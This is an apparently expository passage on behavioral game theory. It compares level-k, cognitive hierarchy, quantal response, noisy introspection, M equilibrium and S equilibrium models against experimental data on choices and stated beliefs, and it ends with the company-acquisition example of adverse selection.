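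The difference between level-k and cognitive hierarchy models matters in a market-entry game, where players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. In experiments, entry rises smoothly with the available room and comes close to equilibrium even when people play only once. Level-k predicts a single jump in entry, at the point where there is room for half the players. In a cognitive hierarchy, higher-level players fill the gaps they expect lower-level players to leave, so its predictions are closer to the data.

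Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson distribution because each extra step of reasoning strains working memory. In this distribution, the ratio of level k players to level k − 1 players is τ/k, where τ is the average number of steps, so the ratio falls as k rises. They estimate that an average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. One is the "beauty contest", in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium everyone names zero, but the average in experiments is usually between 20 and 35. Level 0 players average 50, so level 1 players name 33. With τ = 1.61, the median estimate from 24 data sets, I calculate an overall average of about 33.

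The model fits the two-player version less well. The lower number always wins, so anyone who takes even one step of reasoning should name zero. People name zero more often with two players than with three, but far less often than the model predicts.

### Players who differ in precision

Players in cognitive hierarchy models best respond to beliefs that may be wrong, while players in quantal response equilibrium (QRE) have correct beliefs but don't always best respond. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) puts both into one family of models. Each player chooses by the logit rule with their own precision λ. Everyone knows how a player with any given λ would choose, but players may disagree about how common each λ is. This general model, called subjective QRE, rules out very little unless those disagreements are restricted.

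In heterogeneous QRE, players differ in λ but all know its true distribution. They therefore all make the same, correct forecast of choice frequencies, and the model fails in g2 for the same reason as ordinary QRE.

In truncated QRE, each player knows the true distribution of λ only up to some limit and acts as if nobody had a λ above it. The limit rises with the player's own λ, so more precise players also have more accurate beliefs. Rogers and colleagues give several reasons for this assumption, including that people tend to overrate their own skill and that a careless player who could work out what a better player would do would probably just copy it.

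To get from truncated QRE to cognitive hierarchy, suppose that λ can only be 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, in Poisson proportions, and that players are aware only of people with a lower λ than their own. Players with λ = 0 choose at random. The next group makes a noisy reply to random play, and as γ grows this becomes a best reply, which is what level 1 does in a cognitive hierarchy. The group above then faces almost the same mixture of opponents as level 2 in a cognitive hierarchy, and its reply also becomes a best reply. The same argument carries up through the levels, and it works for almost all games, the exceptions being those in which some level faces an exact tie. In the A and B game with τ = 1.5, I get these chances of playing A:

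| | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 10 | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 62% | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 64% | 39% | below 0.1% | 0% |

With a small γ, level 1 is so careless that level 2 still prefers A.

### Seventeen games and a bet

Rogers and colleagues tested these models on 74 students at Caltech and UCLA, who played seventeen games once each. They measured fit by the negative log-likelihood of the 1,210 choices, where a lower value means a better fit.

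| Model | Parameters fitted to each game | One set of parameters for all games |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,329 | 1,329 |
| QRE | 1,134 | 1,192 |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 1,132 | 1,183 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1,103 | 1,239 |
| Truncated QRE | 1,093 | 1,164 |
| Best possible fit | 1,055 | 1,055 |

Letting λ differ between people hardly improves the fit if they all have correct beliefs. Letting them also underestimate others helps more. Cognitive hierarchy fits better than QRE when τ can vary from game to game, but worse when it can't. The values of τ for individual games range from 0 to almost 14, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that τ measures how far people think. When one model is fitted to all the games, the average number of steps is 0.53 in the cognitive hierarchy but 1.57 in truncated QRE. Allowing for careless replies brings the cognitive hierarchy estimate back to about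 1.5, the value Camerer and colleagues had found.

Two of the games show where each kind of model fails. One is a version of matching pennies in which the experimenters listed one of each player's options twice.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right | Column: Right (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 50, 10 | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |
| **Row: Down** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |
| **Row: Down (copy)** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |

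Row played Up 78% of the time, which made Column's average payoff about 12 from Left and about 18 from Right, yet Column chose Left 71% of the time. No theory in which players have correct beliefs and choose better options more often allows this. A level-1 Column player assumes that Row's three options, two of which count as Down, are equally likely, and so expects Down two thirds of the time and chooses Left. The fitted cognitive hierarchy model predicts 73% Up and 50% Left, while QRE predicts 51% and 33%.

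In the other game, also with three options, 63% chose the third, C, which is the best reply to itself. Level 1 chooses B, level 2 replies to B with A, level 3 replies to A with B, and the cycle never reaches C. The cognitive hierarchy model fits best at τ = 0, where everyone chooses at random. QRE predicts that 64% choose C.

The students also played a betting game 25 times. The computer draws one of four states with equal chances.

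| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff if both bet | 67 | 7 | 55 | 19 |
| Player 2's payoff if both bet | 3 | 63 | 15 | 51 |

If either player declines to bet, each gets 36 on average. Player 1 learns only whether the state is in the first pair (1 and 2) or the second (3 and 4). Player 2 can recognise states 1 and 4 but can't tell 2 from 3. In state 1, Player 2 obviously shouldn't bet. A Player 1 who realises this won't bet in states 1 and 2, because Player 1 could only win in state 1. Player 2 should then refuse in states 2 and 3, and after one more step Player 1 should refuse in states 3 and 4.

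Player 2 bet only 5.5% of the time in state 1 and 96.7% of the time in state 4, but about 45% of the time in states 2 and 3. To explain the betting in the middle states, QRE needs so much noise that it also predicts 12.9% in state 1 and 78.7% in state 4. Truncated QRE predicts 4.8% and 95.2%, and it fit best of the four models. It has one more parameter than QRE or cognitive hierarchy, but it fit enough better that Rogers and colleagues rejected both.

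### Guesses that grow noisier

In truncated QRE, players are noisy and unaware of anyone more precise than themselves. In Goeree and Holt's *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004), players expect noise in others, and it increases with every further step of "what does she think that I think", because thinking further ahead is harder, as it is in chess. Let μ = 1/λ measure the noise. A player's choice is a logit reply with noise μ₀ to a forecast of the other's choice. That forecast is itself a logit reply with noise μ₁ to what the player thinks the other expects, and so on, with the noise rising without limit. Very deep guesses are therefore practically random, so it doesn't matter where the chain starts.

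The table shows the calculation for the A and B game when the noise starts at 0.5 and doubles at every step. The calculation runs from bottom to top.

| | Noise μ | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| Row's choice | 0.5 | 62% |
| Row's forecast of Column's choice | 1 | 59% |
| What Row thinks Column expects of Row | 2 | 55% |
| One step further | 4 | 53% |
| Two steps further | 8 | 51% |

Row's forecast is closer to an even split than Row's choice, even though both players are alike. The forecasts in Goeree and García-Pola's data were also closer to an even split than the choices. The gap in my example is much smaller than theirs, but it is in the same direction and occurs without any errors in reporting.

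The other theories are special cases of noisy introspection. If the noise is zero for k steps and infinite after that, the result is level-k. If the noise is the same at every step and the chain of reasoning converges, the result is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), or a Nash equilibrium if there is no noise. Noisy introspection also gives a single prediction in games that have several Nash equilibria.

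Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) tested whether people expect noise in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*. They used a game Arad and Rubinstein designed to suit level-k. Ten boxes in a row contain the numbers 11 to 20. Players receive the number in the box they choose, plus 20 if their box is immediately to the left of the other player's. A player who doesn't think about the opponent should take 20, so level 1 takes 19, level 2 takes 18 and level 3 takes 17. When the numbers were in their natural order, 77% of choices were at levels 1 to 3.

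They then rearranged the boxes to run from 19 down to 11, with 20 still at the far right. The position of each level stays the same, so level 1 should now take the box with 11, and level 9 should take 19. People mostly took 19 or 20. Choosing 19 gives up only 1 compared with 20, and it wins the bonus if the other player chooses 18. This choice makes sense only for someone who expects others' choices to be scattered. Just adding errors to the choices in a level-k model would not produce so many people at level 9.

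The participants' forecasts also fit the level-k model poorly. A level-k player should put all the weight on one box, but none of the 216 forecasts in this treatment did, and 87% spread the weight over three to seven boxes.

Noisy introspection has its own failures. In *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, Wolff (2023) had people request €27, €30 or €33 and paid them only if their opponent requested a different amount. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, players request these amounts 26%, 34% and 40% of the time, and QRE, level-k and cognitive hierarchy also make higher amounts more popular. The 168 participants requested them 31%, 21% and 48% of the time. When Wolff asked for their beliefs, about half reported beliefs that fit one to three steps of noisy introspection. Another quarter thought the middle amount was the most likely and the other two about equally likely, a belief that no number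 of steps produces. These participants chose €27 especially often, and without them the dip at €30 disappears.

### Do people hold the beliefs that the models require?

Goeree and García-Pola compared every belief stated in their thirteen games with the beliefs of level-k players. Only 3.7% matched any level. The highest share was 22%, in G1, and no beliefs matched in four of the games. This is a demanding test of level-k because each level allows only one exact forecast. A level-1 player must assign equal thirds, and higher-level players must usually be certain of a single option. It doesn't test cognitive hierarchy, where a level-2 player with three options and τ = 1.5 assigns 73% probability to the option that level 1 chooses and 13% to each of the others. That looks much more like the beliefs people report.

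A second test doesn't depend on how precisely people report their beliefs. It uses G2 and G3, three-player games with different payoffs but the same chain of best replies. In both, level 1 chooses Y and all higher levels choose B, so the same mix of levels should lead to the same choices.

| | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2: chosen | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| G3: chosen | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| G2: average stated belief | 25% | 40% | 35% |
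| G3: average stated belief | 22% | 46% | 32% |

Choices differ significantly between G2 and G3 (p < 0.001), but beliefs don't (p > 0.6). In the level-k model, only level-0 players choose R, so matching the data requires 60% of players to be level 0 in G2 but about 20% in G3. Goeree and García-Pola point out that Y is the best reply to a much wider range of beliefs in G2 than in G3. People with similar, imprecise beliefs will therefore choose differently in the two games. The level-k model doesn't capture this because each step includes only the best reply to one exact belief.

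Like regular QRE, these models can't fit the two-player game g2, even though they don't require correct beliefs. In g2, B is better than Y only for a player who expects R more often than Y. Every model in this section starts from random play, in which R and Y are equally common. Against random play, B and Y are equally good and R is worse, so a player who splits ties evenly chooses Y more often than R. A player who expects this prefers Y to B, and the same happens at every later step. Y should therefore be at least as common as B at every level, with or without noise, but people mostly chose B.

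### First encounters and level 0

Goeree and García-Pola's participants played most games fifteen times and saw their opponents' choices, but *Cognitive Hierarchy*, a follow-up to the 2004 paper, presents the model as a theory of games that people play once, before they can learn, and of the starting point in repeated games. Defenders of these models can therefore fairly object to the 3.7%, and to some extent to the comparison of G2 and G3. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker and by Polonio and Coricelli, in which people played each game once. Many of them chose like level 1 and also expected their opponent to be level 1, whereas under level-k, someone who chooses like level 1 should expect random play.

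The other objection is that the failures come from assuming that level 0 plays randomly. Camerer and colleagues call this a "placeholder assumption" that later research could relax. If level 0 in g2 favoured R or B, the argument above would no longer hold. But level 0 determines what every other level does, so a researcher who can choose it after seeing the data can explain a great deal. Goeree and colleagues compare this to "doing theory with a dummy variable". To use this freedom fairly, researchers have to measure level 0 separately.

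### Reading level 0 from messages

In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a method that Burchardi and Penczynski developed in 2014 to measure how many steps people reason. Two people form a team and share its earnings. Each sends the other a suggested choice and a message arguing for it. Then both make a final choice, and one of the two choices counts. People have a reason to explain their thinking because the message is their only way to influence their partner. Research assistants then read the messages and recorded how many steps of reasoning each contained and what the writer assumed about people who don't think strategically.

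At the University of Virginia, 72 participants played the beauty contest with a target of two thirds of the average. Thirty-five of them revealed a belief about level 0, which averaged 58. The eleven people whose messages showed no strategic reasoning (level 0) suggested 50 on average. The distribution of beliefs was statistically indistinguishable from the distribution of level-0 choices. Those choices were consistent with uniform random play, the usual assumption about level 0, although eleven people are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution.

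In the rearranged 11–20 game, level 0 should always take 20, but only 12 of the 31 people classified as level 0 did, and eight took 19. The best reply to what these 31 people did is 19, which would make 19 a level-1 choice instead of a level-9 one. The box for 19 is at the far left, so nobody can undercut it, and level 2 would take 20. Wang and colleagues suggest this as an additional explanation for why 19 and 20 were popular.

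But this explanation relies on what level-0 players did, and the other participants' beliefs were different. On average, they put a 70% probability on 20. Given that belief, the box with 11 in it pays 25 and the one with 19 pays about 21, so they should have taken 11, but few did. The messages also suggest a simpler motive, since 34 of the 47 people who suggested 19 or 20 mentioned wanting a safe payoff.

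Messages may also give a steadier measure of a person's level than choices do. People's choices in the two games were almost uncorrelated (−0.02). Levels based on messages had a correlation of 0.26 or 0.27, depending on how generously the assistants interpreted the messages, though neither figure is significant at the 5% level.

### Levels in a repeated game

Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, classified people by both their choices and their stated beliefs. In their study, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each against a new opponent. After every round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. At the start of each game, students picked one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought each strategy was.

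Measuring beliefs is necessary here because players at different levels can make the same choice. When the payoff from cooperation is low, always defecting is the best reply both to an opponent who picks a strategy at random and to one who always defects. When a student always defects, only the student's forecast of the opponent's play shows whether the student is at level 1 or level 2.

Gill and Rosokha counted a student as a given level if both the forecast and the choice came close enough, in payoff terms, to what that level requires. When they allowed more error, more students fit some level, but more also fit more than one level. They settled on the tolerance that put the most students in exactly one level, a payoff loss of 11% to 12%.

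| | Only level 1 | Only level 2 | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| 25th game | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

These results support level-k much more than the 3.7% from Goeree and García-Pola's games does, partly because of the tolerance and partly because the students were new to the game. In the first game, 187 of the 394 students belonged to groups whose typical forecast gave all ten strategies roughly equal chances, which is what a level-1 player believes. By the 25th game, only 113 did. About a third of the students fit neither level, even though the tolerance was chosen to classify as many as possible.

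Among students who fit exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. That supports the idea that levels measure how far people think. The rise in level 2 with experience is harder to interpret, because by the last game the students had watched 24 opponents play. Where many of those opponents behaved like level 1, a student who remembered what they did would report the same forecast as one who had worked it out.

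## What changes if beliefs need only support the choices made?

Level-k and related models specify how players form their beliefs, but few of the beliefs people report match the models' predictions exactly. M equilibrium, which Goeree and Louis published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, makes no assumption about where beliefs come from. A player's belief need only lead them to rank the options as they would if they knew how the others actually play.

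A wrong belief often leads to the same choice as a correct one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a player defects whether or not their forecast is right. In Ochs's game, Heads is Row's best reply whenever Row believes Column will play Heads with a probability above 1/5. If Column plays Heads 30% of the time and Row expects 80%, the forecast is off by 50 percentage points, but Heads is still the better choice. If Row expects 10%, the forecast is off by only 20 points, but it makes Tails look better when Heads is better.

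Goeree and Louis call a belief consequentially unbiased if it leads to the same ranking of a player's options by expected payoff as the correct belief does. Row's forecast of 80% is consequentially unbiased, unlike the forecast of 10%.

### Constructing an M equilibrium

M equilibrium combines this condition with monotonicity. Write π(ω) for an option's expected payoff given the player's belief, and π(σ) for its expected payoff given what the others really do. For any two of a player's options, j and k:

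- if πⱼ(ω) < πₖ(ω), the player chooses j less often than k;
- πⱼ(ω) < πₖ(ω) exactly when πⱼ(σ) < πₖ(σ).

An M equilibrium is a pair of sets, one of choice frequencies and one of beliefs. Every combination of frequencies from the first set and beliefs from the second must satisfy both conditions, and the sets must be as large as possible. The model has no λ to estimate, and every finite game has at least one M equilibrium.

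Goeree and Louis illustrate the construction with a game of chicken.

| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Row: B** | 1, 10 | 2, 2 |

Each player wants to be the only one to choose A, and if both choose it they get nothing. Suppose Row believes Column will choose A with probability ω. Then A is worth 6 − 6ω to Row and B is worth 2 − ω, so Row prefers A when ω is below 4/5. If Column believes Row will choose A with probability ν, A is worth 10 − 10ν to Column and B is worth 2 − ν, so Column prefers A when ν is below 8/9.

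If both players think A is better, Row must believe that Column chooses A with probability below 4/5, and Column must believe that Row chooses A with probability below 8/9. By monotonicity, both choose A more than half the time. Because their beliefs must be consequentially unbiased, A must also be better against what the other player really does, so Column's true frequency of A is below 4/5 and Row's is below 8/9. These conditions give one M equilibrium. The other cases work the same way.

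| Better option for Row, for Column | Row's belief that Column plays A | Column's belief that Row plays A | Column really plays A | Row really plays A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | below 80% | below 89% | 50–80% | 50–89% |
| A, B | below 80% | above 89% | below 50% | above 89% |
| B, A | above 80% | below 89% | above 80% | below 50% |
| B, B | above 80% | above 89% | impossible | impossible |

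The last case fails because both players would choose B most of the time, and B is better for Row only if Column chooses A more than 80% of the time.

Beliefs in an M equilibrium can be quite wrong. Suppose Column plays A 70% of the time and Row plays A 60% of the time, but Row expects Column to play A 10% of the time and Column expects Row to play it 80% of the time. Row thinks A is worth 5.4 and B 1.9, when they are actually worth 1.8 and 1.3. Column thinks A is worth 2 and B 1.2, when they are actually worth 4 and 1.4. Both players' beliefs are wrong, but both correctly conclude that A is better, so this is part of an M equilibrium.

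### The same choices as QRE, with more beliefs

Any regular QRE lies in an M-equilibrium choice set, because its players choose better options more often and hold correct beliefs, which are always consequentially unbiased.

The converse also holds, borderline cases aside, so researchers can test QRE by comparing the ranking of options by payoff with their ranking by popularity. In the example above, Row plays A 60% of the time, and the true payoffs are 1.8 for A and 1.3 for B. Any continuous, rising curve that stays above zero gives a regular response rule if Row chooses each option with a probability proportional to the curve's height at that option's payoff. We can choose a curve with a height of 0.6 at a payoff of 1.8 and 0.4 at a payoff of 1.3, which makes Row play A exactly 60% of the time against Column's true frequencies. A second curve reproduces Column's frequencies in the same way,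 so the choices are a QRE.

The belief sets are larger because the correct belief is only one of many that produce the right ranking. When A is better for both players, the choice set covers about 12% of all possible pairs of frequencies, and the belief set covers about 71% of all possible pairs of beliefs.

M equilibrium therefore allows a wider range of beliefs than regular QRE, but almost the same choices. No regular QRE allows most people to choose B in g2, so no M equilibrium does either, although the participants' stated beliefs were far from correct. The only choices M equilibrium adds involve options that pay exactly the same. It doesn't restrict how people divide their choices between such options, so it allows the uneven split between clones in g7.

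Goeree and Louis justify consequential unbiasedness by saying there is "no need to change beliefs if doing so leaves choices unaffected". This justification holds exactly only if choices depend on the ranking of the options and not on the size of the payoff differences. In the example, Row thinks A leads by 3.5 when it really leads by 0.5, so Row would still prefer A after learning the truth. But under the logit rule with λ = 1, the probability that Row plays A would fall from 97% to 62%.

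Goeree and Louis's justification holds exactly in what they call μ equilibrium, where a player chooses the better option with a fixed probability, say 60%, however much better it is. Correcting a consequentially unbiased belief then does not change how often the player chooses each option.

### Five games that most theories treat as one

To test the theory, Goeree and Louis had participants play a series of games, facing a new opponent and stating their beliefs in every round. Five of the games were versions of matching pennies, and this is the first.

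| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 20, 10 | 10, 60 |
| **Row: B** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Two players, Row and Column, each choose A or B. Row gains 10 points by matching Column. Column gains 50 by choosing B when Row chooses A, and 10 by choosing A when Row chooses B. In the only Nash equilibrium, Column plays A half the time and Row plays A one time in six.

The experimenters built the other games by adding 40-point bonuses one at a time. In game 2, Row gets 40 more points whenever Column chooses A. Game 3 also gives Column 40 more whenever Row chooses A, game 4 adds 40 for Column whenever Row chooses B, and game 5 adds 40 for Row whenever Column chooses B. Each bonus depends only on the opponent's choice, so the difference between a player's own two options is the same in all five games. Nash equilibrium, logit QRE, level-k and cognitive hierarchy therefore predict that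 people will play all five games identically.

*Online Appendices B–G for M Equilibrium*, by Goeree and Louis, reports pairwise tests comparing the games. Average choices differed at the 5% level in seven of the ten possible pairs, and average beliefs differed in eight. Beliefs also differed from choices in every game.

All five games have the same M equilibrium, in which Column plays A less than half the time and Row plays A between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. In all five, average choices and beliefs fell inside the equilibrium's sets. Row players chose the best reply to their stated beliefs 58% of the time and Column players 72%, compared with 50% for random choice. These rates fit monotonicity.

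This is a modest success, because M equilibrium allows play to differ between the games but does not predict that it will. It does not explain why a bonus that nobody can influence should change what people expect or do.

The test counts more heavily against subjective QRE, the general model by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer that lets players hold different and possibly wrong beliefs about how precise other people are. Its players choose by the logit rule, which responds only to payoff differences. The bonuses do not change those differences, so the model predicts no change in behavior. Explaining the results therefore requires changing the rule that turns payoffs into choices, as well as allowing wrong beliefs.

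Risk aversion can change the belief at which Row switches from B to A. In games 2 to 4, A pays Row 60 or 10 and B pays 50 or 20, so B is safer. If Row's utility is the square root of the payoff, this belief rises from 0.50 to 0.66. In games 1 and 5, Row's options are mirror images of each other, so the switching point stays at 0.50. Beliefs differed least between these two games (p = 0.64), and choices did not differ significantly either (p = 0.09). However, ten points were worth only four euro cents, and risk aversion over such small amounts is hard to justify.

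### One Nash equilibrium, four M equilibria

In their next experiment, Goeree and Louis used two three-option games whose payoffs also differ only by constants. The table shows the chooser's payoffs.

| Own choice | First game: other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y | Second game: other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 80 | 30 | 20 | 75 | 5 | 190 |
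| B | 160 | 30 | 10 | 155 | 5 | 180 |
| Y | 10 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 200 |

Tossing a coin between B and Y is never worse than choosing R, and is usually better. If nobody plays R, Y is better than B. The only Nash equilibrium in both games is therefore for everyone to choose Y.

But both games have four symmetric M equilibria. Suppose a player expects R, B and Y with probabilities r, b and y. Y's expected payoff is then 10 − 80r higher than R's, B's is 80r − 10y higher than R's, and Y's is 10b + 20y − 150r higher than B's. These differences determine which beliefs support each ranking of the choices.

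| Choices, from most to least common | Beliefs that support them |
|---|---|
| B, R, Y | r is above 1/8 |
| B, Y, R | r is below 1/8 and 15r is above b + 2y |
| Y, B, R | 15r is below b + 2y and 8r is above y |
| Y, R, B | 8r is below y |

In each row, the true choice frequencies must meet the same condition as the beliefs. About three quarters of all possible beliefs support the order B, R, Y, which is furthest from the Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium belongs to the order Y, R, B.

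In the first game, people mostly expected and made choices that fit B, R, Y. In the second, the average choice was outside all four M-equilibrium sets. Goeree and Louis used an algorithm to sort the stated beliefs into seven clusters of similar forecasts, and calculated the average choice for each cluster. For five clusters in the second game, the average choice was inside or very close to the choice set that matched the cluster's beliefs. These clusters belonged to different M equilibria, and people in one of them essentially played the M equilibrium that contains the Nash equilibrium.

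Goeree and Louis interpret this as a coordination failure. Each group plays a sensible M equilibrium, but the groups play different ones. Most other theories would not predict this failure, since the game has only one equilibrium under them.

But the clusters show only that people's choices suited their own beliefs, not that those beliefs were consequentially unbiased, which depends on the opponents they really faced. The computer matched people at random, so every cluster faced the same mixture of opponents. Choices in the second game were scattered around equal thirds, and B pays the most and Y the least whenever more than one choice in eight is R. So participants who expected otherwise and chose Y picked the worst option. M equilibrium helps describe how participants disagreed, but the group as a whole was not in an M equilibrium.

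The theory also doesn't predict which M equilibrium people will play. In a 2018 draft, Goeree and Louis suggested that the large payoff of 200 each when both players choose Y in the second game drew some people to Y, while others kept to the safer options. In the 2021 version, they suggest instead that no option stands out because all three have similar best and worst payoffs. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known. A third possibility is that people also care about the other player's earnings, in which case the clusters fit M equilibrium almost perfectly.

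Two further games are less puzzling. In the first, logit QRE can't produce the order B, R, Y, from most to least common choice. Logit play starts with all three equally common. Because Y pays slightly more than R whenever those two are equally common, play moves to the side where Y is more common than R and never crosses back. Yet 62% of choices fell in the region for B, R, Y, which other regular response rules can reach. The rest of the choices suggested another split between M equilibria.

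The other game has six Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and theorists had predicted that play would not settle on any of them. It has a single symmetric M equilibrium, in which R is the most common choice. People mostly chose R, although their beliefs varied widely. This is a weak test of M equilibrium, because R never pays less than either of the other options, so anyone who compares the rows will choose it.

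### Only the best option has to agree

Goeree and García-Pola designed S equilibrium to fix two problems with M equilibrium. One is that its choice sets can be too large. Suppose one option pays $10 and the other pays nothing, whatever the other player does. Nearly everyone will take the $10, but M equilibrium allows any share from half upwards, because its choice sets include random play.

The sets can also be too small. In g3, the only regular QRE has everyone choosing each option a third of the time, so that is also the only M equilibrium. The three options then have equal expected payoffs, and players' beliefs must make them equal too, which happens only if players expect exactly equal thirds. Goeree and García-Pola attribute this to the requirement that beliefs rank even the inferior options correctly. A person who has found the best option has little reason to work out which of the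 others is second.

Goeree and García-Pola therefore replace the full ranking with two weaker conditions:

- the options that are best given the player's belief are the same ones that are best given what the others really do;
- the player chooses every other option less than ε times as often as the most popular one.

Goeree and García-Pola estimate ε, a number between 0 and 1, from the data. They expect it to be larger in more complex games, where the best option is harder to find. If ε is 0.1, more than 91% of people must take the $10.

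In the game of chicken, the S equilibria are smaller versions of the M equilibria, because ranking two options is the same as picking the better one. With ε at 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose A more than two thirds of the time. With ε at 0.1, each player must choose their better option more than 91% of the time. B is better for Row once Column plays A more than 80% of the time, so the equilibrium in which both mostly play A disappears.

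S equilibrium also allows unequal choices in g3, because Y, the most common choice, was the best reply to both the actual choices and the average belief. But ε has to be nearly 0.8, because people chose B 79% as often as Y. The experiment had two sessions of g3, and the average choice in one of them falls outside every S-equilibrium set, so the fit is worse than it looks from the average across both.

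In g2, S equilibrium allows 88% of people to choose B, and it doesn't need wrong beliefs to do so. The correct belief is always among those that support an S equilibrium, so people with correct beliefs could make every choice it allows. S equilibrium succeeds where regular QRE fails because it treats inferior options alike, as Selten's trembles do. Goeree and García-Pola prove that the S equilibrium choice sets, taken over all values of ε, contain exactly the equilibria with such trembles.

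If beliefs may be wrong, a difference between people's stated forecasts and the true frequencies no longer refutes the theory. The same experiment can test whether those forecasts meet the weaker condition of supporting the choices people made.

### How many stated beliefs pass the test?

Across Goeree and García-Pola's thirteen games, 78.2% of individual forecasts gave the same best option as the observed choices. This share varied widely between games.

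| Game | Consequentially unbiased beliefs | Game | Consequentially unbiased beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 96.3% | g5 | 82.1% |
| G2 | 65.6% | g6 | 98.2% |
| G3 | 97.8% | g7 | 60.0% |
| g1 | 98.3% | g8 | 100% |
| g2 | 100% | g9 | 66.7% |
| g3 | 58.8% | g10 | 95.0% |
| g4 | 98.2% | | |

The 100% for g2 is misleading because nobody could have failed. B and Y tie against the observed choices, so both count as best. R never pays more than B, so B or Y is a best option under any belief.

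The 78.2% total is also inconsistent with the 100% for g2. Weighting each game by its number of observations gives 83.5%. The same weights reproduce the 63.8% that Goeree and García-Pola report for best replies, so the weights are not the problem. The total would be 78.2% if the figure for g2 were about 52%, which is plausible under a stricter count. If one more of the 240 choices had been R, B would have been the only best option, and a belief would then have passed only if it gave R a higher probability than Y.

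A pass rate also means little unless we know how easy the test is. The next table compares the pass rate with the share of all possible beliefs that would pass, which is the rate we would expect if forecasts were drawn uniformly at random.

| Game | Best option against actual choices | Stated beliefs that pass | All possible beliefs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | B | 98.3% | 92% |
| g2, if B and Y both count | B and Y | 100% | 100% |
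| g2, if only B counts | B | about 52% | 50% |
| g3 | Y | 58.8% | 33% |

In g1 almost any forecast would pass, so the high pass rate is little evidence of what people understood. The theory doesn't require them to understand much, though, and its condition does hold in g1. In g3, where the test is harder to pass, people did much better than chance, but four in ten still made forecasts under which the wrong option was best. In g2, if only B counts, they did no better than chance. The 78.2% therefore depends heavily on which games the experimenters included.

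### Where the beliefs come from

Goeree and Louis describe M equilibrium as "agnostic as to how beliefs form", and the same is true of S equilibrium. Both theories identify beliefs that could persist but don't explain how people come to hold them.

Requiring beliefs only to support choices does not explain why people would stay wrong as they learn from experience. Goeree and Louis compare their approach to self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993 for games played in several moves. Its players can be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes, and they stay wrong because they never see those moves. In an M equilibrium, players can be wrong about things they see every round. Participants in g2 greatly overestimated how often others chose R, though they saw each opponent's choice. Such an error may be harmless, but an attentive person would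 correct it anyway. The theories assume that people stop revising a forecast once revising it would no longer improve their payoffs, and neither experiment tested this assumption.

### Data from other laboratories

The teams that proposed the two theories also ran the experiments above. Other teams ran experiments for different purposes, but some of their results are relevant to the same conditions.

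In Friedman and Ward's game with X = 40, Player 2's typical forecast made the wrong option look better, and most people in that role chose it, so their beliefs were not consequentially unbiased. M equilibrium rules this out, and so does S equilibrium at any value of ε.

In Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's experiment, people's choices followed the ranking of payoffs under their stated beliefs, as monotonicity requires, but not the ranking under their opponents' actual choices. In an M equilibrium the two rankings have to agree. S equilibrium requires them to agree only on the best option, so this result doesn't refute it.

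Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer ran a matching-pennies game with duplicated options, and its results contradict both theories even without data on beliefs. Column mostly chose Left, which was the worse option against Row's actual choices. The students played the game only once, so they could not learn from experience that Row usually chose Up. Goeree and Louis could fairly object that they intend M equilibrium for choices and beliefs that have settled, "e.g. toward the end of an experiment", and that the students' choices and beliefs had not settled.

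## What changes if players misread what others' choices reveal?

In almost every game so far, both players knew everything about the payoffs, so they only needed beliefs about how often the other would choose each option. But often the other person knows something you don't. Someone selling a used car knows how it runs, and a rival bidder may have a better estimate of what the item is worth. A player can then forecast exactly how often others will say yes and still lose money by ignoring how their answer depends on what they know.

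### Bidding for a company

Samuelson and Bazerman published the standard example in 1985. A buyer makes a single bid, b, for a company. The company is worth v to its owner, and v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows v. The buyer would run the company better, so it is worth 1.5v to the buyer. The owner sells if b is at least v.

Both sides could gain from a sale at any v, yet the buyer should bid nothing. An owner accepts a bid of b only if v is at most b, so the companies bought at that price are worth b/2 on average to their owners and 0.75b to the buyer. The buyer therefore loses a quarter of the bid on average with each purchase. A purchase happens with probability b/100, so the average payoff from bidding b is −b²/400.

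A buyer might know how often owners accept each bid but not connect acceptance with value. The average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer, so this buyer chooses the bid b that maximises (75 − b)·b/100, which is 37.5.

| Bid | Chance that the owner accepts | Payoff this buyer expects | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20% | 11.0 | −1.0 |
| 37.5 | 37.5% | 14.1 | −3.5 |
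| 60 | 60% | 9.0 | −9.0 |

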